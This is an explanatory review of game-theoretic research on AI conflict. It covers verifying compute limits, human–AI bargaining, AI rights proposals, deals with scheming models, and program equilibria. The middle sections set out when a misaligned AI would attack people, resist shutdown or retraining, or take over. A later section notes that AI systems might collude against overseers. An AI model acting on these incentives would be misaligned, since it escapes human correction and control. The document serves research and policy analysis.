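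Cankaya and colleagues have published only a specification, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The device is meant to stop the results of secret computation from leaving, though it wouldn't directly prevent the computation itself. It works only if inspectors can make sure the results have no other way out, such as a hidden cable. The secure facility would also have to rerun AI computations and get matching results, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues leave to other researchers.

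### Promises to limit research

Limits on chips may not be enough if researchers can make AI more capable with very few of them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports an earlier finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. The later stages of research are easier to detect because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at a large scale, and researchers need more chips to find out which ones work.

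Scher lists 28 measures that might help, some of which aren't ready to use. Many would apply directly to companies. Full-time outside auditors could work inside AI developers, much as American nuclear regulators have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations to inspectors, provided the inspectors could be sure that it saw all the code and that nobody had manipulated it. A company could also have at least five employees from different divisions sign regular statements that no banned research was under way, since each extra signer would be another person who might expose a secret project.

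These measures could make a company's promise more credible than a policy it writes, interprets and revises itself. A published policy puts the company's reputation at stake, but a company, like a state, may care less about its reputation once it has a large lead. Outside auditors also provide information before a violation causes damage, but they can't prevent the damage unless a regulator or a contract gives somebody the power to act on what they find.

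Secret government projects are harder to detect. Scher suggests rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and international search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections that the inspected state cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so. Scher estimates that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Automation could make the remaining work harder to find, since AI systems that do research are much easier to copy and conceal than human researchers.

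### The US–China dialogue of 2026

In September 2026, after weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter AI regulation, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI that would meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, uses "super intelligence" because it is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, quotes statements from both governments. Both governments describe the dialogue in almost the same words, as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and announce a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

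The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports remarks that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made on November 10, shortly before a planned meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen. Bessent expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in control of the technology. He also warned that their interests would not always coincide.

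The dialogue is a statement of intentions. The published terms don't limit what either country may build or penalise either for breaking a promise, so they leave both sides' incentives much as they were. The incident channel could provide useful information after an accident, because both governments would want to show that it wasn't an attack. It would be less useful after a real attack, because the attacker could also call it an accident. Shared testing methods might help the two sides agree on how capable a given model is, which could prevent some dangerous misjudgements, but only if they also shared results they could trust.

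Trump showed little interest in committing himself to restraint. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report from the same month with the headline that Trump thinks a smart president is all that's needed to rein in AI. Even a rival that believed this would have to consider whether the next president would rein it in.

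### Whether the parties would accept real constraints

Restraint devices work only if the penalty still matters to a state that has become dominant, or if the state can't undo the restriction. Verification doesn't need a penalty of its own, but it assumes that a dangerous project requires more chips than a country can hide and that someone will respond to a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what that response would be and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Location checks for chips are the closest to being used of the proposals described here, while the deposits, shields and automatic penalties exist only as ideas.

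A leader also has little reason to accept a constraint unless it expects to be attacked for refusing. In the earlier example, an aggressive leader that refused would gain 1 if its rival held back and lose 0.2 if the rival attacked. It would accept a binding restriction only if it thought the probability of being attacked for refusing was at least 83%. A restrained leader would accept at a much lower probability, because it gives up nothing it wants. Aggressive leaders, which most need restraining, therefore find the strongest devices least attractive, and nuclear weapons may make the threat of attack too weak to change their minds.

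Verification is more likely to work where one side can impose it. Avellar and Grunewald report that a US House committee unanimously approved a bill in March 2026 that would require location checks on exported AI chips. A buyer who needs the chips may have to agree to the checks. Two countries that each hope to win the AI race have no comparable leverage over each other, and each would have to open its own data centres to inspect the other's.

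## Bargaining between humans and AI systems

An AI system could itself be a party to a conflict if it pursued goals that people did not want it to have. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to this case. He argues that the two main causes of war in Fearon's account, misjudged strength and promises that nobody can believe, would both be especially likely.

### When the model applies

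Goldstein considers only AI systems that meet three conditions: their goals conflict with people's, they can anticipate what others will do and plan around it, and their abilities are roughly human-level. People could switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one would have no reason to bargain because it would be sure to win everything in dispute without losing anything.

He expects conflicting goals because developers can instil goals in a system only indirectly, through training, and behaviour that looks right in training may change in new conditions. More power and resources would also help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals might all compete with people for them.

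The systems would also have to act together on a large scale. Goldstein thinks they could do so without a government, perhaps by voting online, pooling money in cryptocurrency and starting with strikes against the companies that use them. They could also fight a civil war inside a state with weak institutions. Humans have a similar difficulty, since no government can make a deal for all of humanity.

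### Misjudged strength and broken promises

Nobody has fought a war between humans and AI systems, and scores on AI tests do not give the odds of winning one. Biological weapons might be useless against computers, and the fighting might be over control of the internet instead of land. Training also gives AI systems strategies that no developer designed and that researchers struggle to interpret.

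Goldstein gives three reasons to expect the two sides to disagree about their odds of winning. AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, either side may bluff, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may be certain that they would win. As in Fearon's $100 example, such overconfidence can leave no settlement that both sides would accept.

Promises would be hard to believe because AI keeps getting more powerful. More data and computation improve AI systems fairly predictably, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may increasingly help to build better AI. As in other cases of shifting power, the declining side (here, people) has a reason to attack early. Some obvious compromises would also shift power. Letting an AI system improve itself a little would strengthen it, while accepting an off-switch would weaken it.

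Goldstein adds that a war between humans and AI systems could be worse because it may be harder to limit. Human enemies often limit their wars by stopping at what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, such as a river or a ban on poison gas, which both sides recognise without discussion. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. But AI systems may have no civilians or cities for us to spare in exchange for ours, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

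His remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on how fast they grow, and a territory for AI systems, such as Antarctica. Some of these might work against each other. A territory would give both sides a border to respect, but it would also make it easier for AI systems to organise an army.

### Why each side would attack

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes a legal remedy. The paper starts from a game between people and a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals people do not want. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Human attacks include shutting the system down, retraining it or forcing it to work only for people. An attack by the system is any attempt to disempower people permanently.

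| | People attack | People ignore the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | Each gets 1,000 | AI system gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| **AI system ignores people** | AI system gets 0, people get 5,000 | Each gets 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore its dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked.

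Salib and Goldstein's model of conflict between humans and AI systems is a Prisoner's Dilemma because it assumes that each side does better by attacking a peaceful opponent than by leaving it alone. They acknowledge that other payoffs would produce Chicken, or a game in which each side attacks only because it fears that the other will. They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these to escape.

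The threat of legal punishment does not help in this game, because an AI system that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose by breaking the law.

### Why a right not to be harmed would do little

Suppose the law forbade people to delete an AI system or change its goals without good reason, but still let them make it work for them all the time. Salib and Goldstein model this case as a game in which people choose to exploit the system or ignore it, and the system chooses to attack or obey. If people exploit it and it obeys, it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. It would get only 1,000 by attacking instead, and people would get only 3,000 by ignoring it, so neither side gains by switching on its own.

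However, this peace would be fragile. The AI system has to believe that people will respect its rights, even though they could get 5,000 by attacking it while it obeyed. It also has to believe that people will keep respecting those rights as it grows more powerful and they have more reason to fear it.

Whether such a right can keep the peace also depends on the payoffs. People must give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI system, and must keep more than 3,000 to make exploitation worthwhile for themselves. They can do both if attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000. If it is worth 3,999, they cannot, because giving up even 1,000 leaves them with 2,999.

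Salib and Goldstein assume that whatever such a right gives the AI system, people lose. This assumption seems too strict for some rights. Storing a retired system instead of deleting it would presumably cost its developer little, and the system might value this a great deal. But an AI system would still need a reason to believe that people would honor cheap protections like this one.

### How contracts are meant to keep the peace

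Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. Their argument begins with an ordinary sale. If both buyer and seller keep their word, each gets a payoff of 3. If one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Without a court, both would cheat, so they don't trade and get 1 each. If a court can make a cheater pay compensation, the cheater gets only 2, and both do better by keeping their word.

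People and an AI system could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But they could make small deals that a court could enforce, such as people giving the system computing time in return for the design of a vaccine.

Each such deal is worth 3 to each side, compared with 5,000 from a surprise attack. But an attack ends the relationship, so the attacker loses all future deals. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner if both expect at least that many deals.

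The other two rights make the contracts worth having. Without property rights, a government could confiscate whatever the AI system earned. Without the right to sue, people could threaten to damage the system unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves, since either could suddenly shift power. They also oppose broad privacy rights, which would make an AI system's strength harder to judge.

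Contracts make peace possible but do not guarantee it, because each side should still attack if it expects the other to. When trade would bring each side 5,001 in total, a side should trade only if it is 99.9% sure that the other will too, but when trade would bring 14,000, being 10% sure is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, before AI systems are able to attack. This would be a believable sign of good intentions because people would be giving up labour that they could have taken by force.

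The argument also depends on how much each side cares about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their calculation and say that including it would generally only increase the number of deals needed. That is true only if the sides are extremely patient. With their numbers, if each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. The loss per deal must be below 0.06% for dealing to be better than attacking. A small chance after each deal that the relationship will end has the same effect as this loss.

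Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the idea, but they come from groups of people who had broadly similar abilities and could not expect to stop needing each other.

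### What people could still sell

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something that AI systems want to buy. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to sell even if AI became better than them at every task. They compare such an AI to a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because doing it herself would mean losing $500 of legal work. An AI system might hire people to maintain its computers for the same reason.

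Whether an AI system has reason to hire people depends on which resource it lacks. If it is short of computer chips, it can save them by hiring people, who don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, people are competitors, because they need energy too. Salib and Goldstein concede that the system would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

They reply that a more capable AI system might solve the energy shortage, for example by helping to build fusion reactors, and would then have reason to trade again. This is possible, but the argument shows only that some trade could benefit both sides, not that people's work would be worth more to an AI system than the land and power stations it could take from them.

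A predictable end to trade would be a problem even if it were far away. Suppose both sides know that trade will become worthless after the 10,000th deal. At that deal, neither has enough future trade to lose to deter it from attacking, so both attack. Knowing this, both would rather attack at the 9,999th deal, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier deal, so they attack at the first. Salib and Goldstein say that at worst, rights would delay a conflict that would otherwise happen immediately. But in their game, rights would not delay the conflict if both sides knew when trade would end. An uncertain end is less damaging, provided it is unlikely to come soon.

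### When an AI system gains by taking over

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when an AI system would rather seize control than keep working under human oversight. In his model, the system earns a reward of 1 in each period it runs, and people shut it down with probability p per period. It can permanently end this risk by taking over, at a one-time cost of C. It values each period's reward at a fraction γ of the previous period's.

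Cooperating is then worth 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)) to the system, and taking over at once is worth γ / (1 − γ) − C. If γ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1% per period, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − C. The system therefore takes over if C is less than 48.75 periods' worth of reward. If γ is 0.9 and the risk is 10%, it takes over only if C is below 3.74.

Saklakov argues that peace cannot last if the AI system would lose nothing by taking over. People who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first, and a system that expects this has more reason to fight. For peace to be an equilibrium, the system would have to be worse off after a takeover, and people would have to know this. Saklakov warns that checking the incentives of a complex system may require an impractical amount of computation.

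Reassurance alone achieves very little in this model. If a takeover involved no losses, an AI system with γ at 0.99 would still prefer it unless people reduced the risk of shutdown to about 0.01% per period. This resembles Salib and Goldstein's conclusion about a right not to be harmed.

Saklakov reaches a more pessimistic result than Salib and Goldstein because Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the system has no trade with people to lose. Changing either assumption makes a large difference. Suppose γ is 0.99, the risk of shutdown is 1% and a takeover costs nothing. If a failed attempt meant shutdown, the system would attempt a takeover only if it had at least a 51% chance of success. If a takeover always succeeded but ended trade with people, the system would stay peaceful as long as trade roughly doubled its reward in each period.

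Contracts are therefore one way to meet Saklakov's condition for peace, though they would have to be very valuable. Saklakov puts more hope in alignment, which would make a takeover undesirable to the system itself, and in controls that make a takeover likely to fail or to cause the system substantial losses.

### Paying weak AI systems to cooperate

Developers could make deals with AI systems without waiting for new laws. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, the main proposal of 2025, concerns AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to take over. Its example is a company in 2028 that has automated software engineering and cannot tell whether its current model is scheming, with a more capable successor on the way. Paying the current model to reveal its goals and help with safety work might prevent a takeover attempt by a later one.

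*Linkpost making deals with early schemers*, a summary by one of the proposal's authors, says that AI systems powerful enough to take over would probably refuse such deals, but weaker ones might not have better options. If a model thinks it has a 1% chance of taking over and a 50% chance of receiving what the developer promises, the promised reward needs to be worth only 2% as much to it as a takeover. If its chance of taking over were 50%, the reward would have to be worth as much as a takeover.

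Even 2% could be a vast amount if the model wanted as many resources as possible. But a comment published with *Making deals with early schemers* points out that some models might benefit less and less from additional resources. A tiny share of what humanity may one day own could satisfy them, so the commenter considers the case for offering deals extremely strong.

The offer could also reveal which models are scheming, much as a bargaining offer can separate weak opponents from strong ones. But a harmless model might claim to be scheming to get paid, and sceptics may not believe a confession without evidence. The same commenter suggests paying something for an admission and more for convincing evidence.

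A developer may find it harder to make its promise believable to an AI system than a government would with a rival government. The rival can use its own spies to investigate, but *Being honest with AIs* notes that people control much of what AI systems remember and perceive. A model may therefore be unable to tell whether an offer is genuine or part of a test.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends that, where possible, developers make deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, rather than try to make long-term promises credible. For example, a developer could let a model direct some computing time now instead of promising it resources in ten years. However, a model with ambitious goals may care little about anything a developer can deliver so soon.

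Keeping small promises could gradually give a developer a reputation for honesty. However, later models would learn of that reputation largely from data the developer had selected, so outside witnesses or public records of payment would probably make it more convincing. Small payments would also be weak evidence that the developer would keep a promise that had become very expensive.

### Courts and growing power

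Courts can enforce contracts between people and AI systems only while neither side is both able and willing to overpower the courts. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but they expect both sides to leave the courts alone because trade is worth more than conquest. In their account, courts make individual deals reliable but depend on the value of future deals for their own protection.

People might also misuse their control of the courts. Salib and Goldstein mention that Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his loans from them came due. But few governments tax foreign companies so heavily that the companies' property rights become worthless, because that would drive away useful business. An AI system that can't leave has less protection. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether it should also have political rights.

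The rights might speed up the shift in power, because an AI system could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein think this would increase the danger only if a moderately powerful system used its rights to become so strong that it no longer feared war or needed trade. They argue that conflict with a moderately powerful system is practically certain without these rights, so granting them is usually the less risky choice.

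But delaying a conflict can leave people worse off. In one of their examples, war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so people can expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting now. Suppose a lasting peace would give people half of everything, but the AI system would take it all if peace broke down later. Ignoring what people gain in the meantime, granting rights is better for them than fighting now only if peace is more than 80% likely to last. If trade doubled the total to be shared, that threshold would fall to 40%. The case for granting rights is weaker still if people could keep control of the system without doing so.

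Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not improve themselves without human oversight or invest in weapons, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. Fines and trading bans could deter violations because the systems would have something to lose. People could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI system attacked, which might hurt the system much more than it hurt them. These measures work only if people can detect violations, and a system planning a takeover has a strong reason to hide them.

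### Whether a model has goals to bargain over

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the question of what an AI system wants. Salib and Goldstein's argument requires only that the system respond to incentives in a way that consistently serves some goal, not that it be conscious or have feelings. But if rewording an offer could change a model's answer, the developer could infer very little from its acceptance about what it would do later.

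Even if a model's goals are clear, further training could change them before a payment comes due, which is another reason to prefer deals that finish quickly. It may also be unclear who the other party is, since a company can run many copies of a model and soon replace them with a successor. A deal with one system wouldn't necessarily restrain the others, and Saklakov conjectures that a single system with something to gain from seizing power could destabilise peace for everyone.

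## Conditional commitments and clashing demands

If two AI systems can read each other's code, a promise written into one system's code can depend on the other's code, so neither has to trust what the other says. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting.

### A program that cooperates with its own copy

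*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the old observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the same payoffs as before. A submits a program that compares B's program with its own text, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

If B submits the same text, both programs cooperate and each player loses 1. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, so B loses 2 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. B therefore can't gain by changing its program, and neither can A. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

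B can't defect while A cooperates, because A's program cooperates only with programs that cooperate back. The players need no court, reputation or future dealings to cooperate. They may still both defect, because mutual defection is also a program equilibrium. If A submits a program that always defects, B can do no better than defect too.

### Programs that recognise cooperation in other forms

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls equilibria that rely on programs like Tennenholtz's very brittle. If B's programmer adds a blank line or renames a variable, A's program will defect, even though the change doesn't affect how B's program behaves. The players therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which is a lot to expect of rivals whose engineers work separately.

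One fix is for each program to run the other and check what it does. But if A's program runs B's, and B's runs A's, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this endless loop with a program that cooperates without running the other, say, 5% of the time. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would act against it and does the same. When two such programs play each other, each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain stops after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so all the earlier ones do too.

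An opponent that always defects loses nothing in the 5% of cases where Oesterheld's program cooperates and loses 2 in the rest, for an average loss of 1.9. It would have lost only 1 by cooperating. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. His program treats opponents that act alike the same way, so the wording of their code no longer matters.

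A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as its system of logic never proves anything false.

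Two copies of this program can cooperate, even though each has to prove that the other will find a proof. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both copies cooperate. If there were a proof of S, both copies would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. If the copies search for long enough, they find the proof and cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have verified results of this kind with Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs.

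*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes cooperation between proof-searching programs as a proof of concept, and the method is still far from practical use. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, points out that proof-based cooperation has worked only for agents written in a specialised logical language, and considers it hopeless in practice to verify an ordinary program written by an adversary. In a 2013 open tournament, programmers submitted arbitrary programs that could read each other's code. Programs that tried to analyse their opponents did so badly that the top three finishers all ignored the opponent's code and played at random.

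### What conditional commitments can achieve

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved in *A commitment folk theorem* that, in games without private information, two players with a rich enough set of conditional commitments can reach in equilibrium any outcome, or any lottery over outcomes, that gives each player at least the payoff it could get if the other tried to keep that payoff as low as possible. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a special case. A player who chooses a different commitment gains nothing, because it then receives the harshest punishment available. Each player can also make no commitment and play the original game.

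Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs that randomise separately. Kalai and colleagues add lotteries that the players run together, which can greatly increase what both players get. In one of their examples, each player gets 2 if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If the players randomise separately with the same probability of fighting, each can get at most about 3.1 on average. If they toss a coin to decide which of them fights, each gets 5 on average.

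They can toss the coin without a referee. Each player picks heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and A wins if the choices match. A player who picks at random has an even chance of winning whatever the other does, so neither can rig the result.

Some conditional promises contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. To avoid such contradictions, each commitment in their model depends on the text of the other commitment rather than on the resulting action.

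The theorem also covers only the players' interests. When shops promise to match any competitor's price, none of them gains by cutting prices, and customers end up paying what a monopolist would charge. Duclaux and colleagues worry that when one AI system checks another, the two might similarly cooperate against the people relying on the check. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. Transparency that helps rival systems make peace could therefore also help systems collude against their overseers.

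### Language models that read each other's code

Language models may succeed where the programs of 2013 failed, because they can read ordinary code without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it relied mostly on the code's logic rather than on names.

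This accuracy is impressive, but it may not be enough for a binding commitment. If two systems each read the other correctly 88% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be right only 77% of the time. Newer models would presumably do better, but nobody wrote these strategies to mislead a reader, as a rival might.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each copy wrote ten programs in turn for a ten-round game, seeing the opponent's last program and the results before writing the next. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

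The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperators lost only moderately to the other types. The researchers then simulated what would happen if successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable. In a harder game, where players collect coloured coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the pure score-maximisers took over.

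The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version. After that, they relied mainly on the opponent's past moves, much as tit for tat does. This works because the game has ten rounds and the players meet repeatedly. In a one-off crisis there are no past moves to copy, so the experiment is only weak evidence that models would find an equilibrium like Tennenholtz's there.

Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. In his tournament, nine strategies took turns deciding whether to split a prize of 60 equally with another strategy or keep all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and worked out each decision. The highest score, 59.1, went to a strategy called Mirror, which shares only with strategies that would share with it. A strategy that always shared scored 48.1, and one that always took everything came last with 40.4. Two other models, GPT-5.6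 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each agreed with at least 96% of the 81 decisions.

Strategies written in plain language can work despite differences in wording that would make Tennenholtz's program fail, but they leave more to the reader's judgement. When Mirror meets itself, its rule is consistent with both sides sharing and with both sides taking, and the model chose sharing. The ranking also depends on which nine strategies took part. Perhaps most importantly, no strategy could cheat, because the model applied each text exactly as written.

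### Proving that the code is genuine

Outside a tournament, a player could show one program and run another, or run the program it had shown and ignore the result. The Effective Altruism Foundation edition of Clifton's agenda gives the example of two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons simultaneously. Each can read the other's code, but a robot whose program returns "cooperate" may still press "defect" unless something guarantees that the code controls its finger.

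The sealed hardware proposed for confidential negotiations would solve only part of the problem, because it can't certify that the program it runs controls a missile battery, or that the program's owner has no second system that will act differently. The agenda suggests that physical versions of zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might help. Nobody has yet shown how to apply such proofs to a large AI system that acts in the world.

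A further difficulty is that a modern AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which another system can't simply read as it would read a short program. The model could get around this by handing the decision to something simpler. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. The counterpart would then need to understand only the subagent and know that the larger model could not overrule it.

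Commitments are easier to trust when a program controls what is at stake. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) give the example of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that could make a payment if another party's contract meets certain conditions. They also suggest that a country could pass a climate law whose obligations depend on the terms of other countries' laws. The smart contract is easier to trust because it can move digital money without anyone's further consent, whereas a legislature can repeal the climate law.

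### Chicken and the choice among good outcomes

Suppose that these problems had solutions, and that two AI systems could read each other perfectly and bind themselves to anything. They would still have to choose which agreement to make. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is easy, because mutual cooperation is the obvious choice. Chicken is harder. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

| | B dares | B swerves |
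|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | Each gets −9 | A gets 5, B gets 1 |
| **A swerves** | A gets 1, B gets 5 | Each gets 3 |

Every outcome except the collision is efficient, since the payoffs total 6 and neither side can get more unless the other gets less. Each side can guarantee itself at least 1 by swerving. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues therefore implies that conditional commitments can support any division of the 6 that gives each side at least 1. As with conditional disclosure, the theorem does not determine which division results, and A and B rank the divisions in opposite orders.

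If the two sides can't agree, they may choose at random. In the mixed equilibrium, each dares with probability 1/6. A's expected payoff is then 5 × 5/6 − 9 × 1/6 from daring and 3 × 5/6 + 1 × 1/6 from swerving. Both equal 2.67, so A has no reason to prefer either. The two sides collide one time in 36, and each gets 0.33 less on average than if both always swerved.

A worse collision would be rarer in this equilibrium. If it gave each side −99 instead of −9, each would dare with probability 1/51, and they would collide once in 2,601 meetings. But the equilibrium assumes that each side knows exactly how likely the other is to dare. With the payoffs in the table, a side does best to dare every time if it thinks the other's probability of daring is below 1/6. If each side thinks the other is 10% likely to dare, both will dare and they will collide.

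Reading each other's programs does not prevent this, because each side has to choose its program before it can read the other's. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their employers. One employer gets a payoff of 3 from meeting in the first slot and 1 from the second, and the other gets the reverse. Each gets 1 from a third slot. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0.

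Each assistant might expect the other to submit a flexible program, which requests its own employer's favourite slot but gives way to an inflexible program. The best reply to a flexible program is an inflexible one. Insisting on the first slot gets the first assistant's employer 3 if the other program gives way and nothing otherwise, while accepting the second slot gets it 1. Insisting is therefore better if the other program is more than one third likely to give way. If both assistants reason like this, both submit inflexible programs, and the meeting doesn't happen.

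### The race to commit first

A side that commits early enough can avoid the guesswork. If A visibly binds itself to dare before B has chosen, B gets 1 by swerving and −9 by daring, so B swerves and A gets 5. B would gain just as much by binding itself first, so each side has a reason to commit quickly.

If one side clearly wins this race, the demands don't clash, although the loser may resent the result. The danger comes from near ties. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both lock in their demands before either finishes checking, the demands total 120% of the resource.

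Suppose each system commits to its demand at a random moment within the same hour, and verification takes five minutes. The chance that both commit before seeing the other's demand is about 16%. If they hurry and both commit within the same ten minutes, it rises to 75%. Faster verification would reduce this risk only if the systems didn't respond by committing even sooner.

Each system could add an exception to its commitment, demanding 60% unless the other has already locked in a demand that clashes. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that a system might refuse to do this because the other could exploit the exception. If B knows that A will back down when their demands clash, B can safely demand 60% itself, leaving A with 40%.

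Suppose a conflict would leave each side with 10%, and A's exception would make B certain to demand 60%, so A would get 40%. Without the exception, A would get 60% if B gave way and 10% if B had also locked in its demand. A therefore expects to do better without the exception if it thinks B is less than 40% likely to lock in its demand. B can make the same calculation, so both may leave out the exception that would have prevented a conflict.

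A system could also wait to see what the other does instead of racing. This avoids a clash, but the system has to accept 40% whenever the other side is more aggressive. Clifton suggests giving people who oversee AI systems instructions on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage.

### When fairness rules clash

Two systems that shared a standard of fairness would have less reason to race to commit first. Each could commit to accept the fair division and nothing worse for itself, and these commitments would be compatible. However, there are several reasonable standards of fairness, and the two systems may choose different ones.

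Suppose A and B divide a resource worth 1, and B can use no more than half of it. Without an agreement, both get nothing. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. An even split gives the largest product, 0.25, so Nash's rule gives each side 1/2.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each side the same fraction of the most it could get. A could get at most 1 and B at most 0.5. The efficient division that follows this rule gives A 2/3 and B 1/3, which is two thirds of each side's maximum.

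The two rules differ over whether B's limit should matter. Under Nash's rule it doesn't, because the limit excludes only divisions that give B more than half, and the even split is still available. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B's limit reduces the most B could get, so it also reduces B's fair share. Both arguments are sensible, and each side can honestly prefer the rule that favours it.

If A commits to the Kalai–Smorodinsky division and B to Nash's, A demands 2/3 and B demands 1/2. Their demands total 7/6, but there is only 1 to divide. Each would have preferred the other's rule to a conflict, which would leave both with nothing. If each had committed to the other's rule instead, A would demand 1/2 and B 1/3, and a sixth of the resource would go unclaimed.

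Glass's tournament produced a similar clash. One strategy, Cooperation coalition, took from exploiters and from anyone who shared with exploiters. Another, Chivalry, treated each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional sharer. Cooperation coalition took from the unconditional sharer, so Chivalry took from Cooperation coalition, which took from Chivalry in return. Both strategies could cooperate, and both shared with Mirror, but their rules for whom to punish were incompatible.

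### Careful commitments and flexible standards

In the agenda published by the Effective Altruism Foundation, Clifton proposes "careful commitments". While an ordinary commitment in this setting is a threat to cause a conflict unless the other side gives up the whole prize, a careful commitment is a threat to do so only if the other side rejects a particular split. The split must give each side more than it would expect from the original contest, and Clifton suggests estimating these expected payoffs from the mixed equilibrium.

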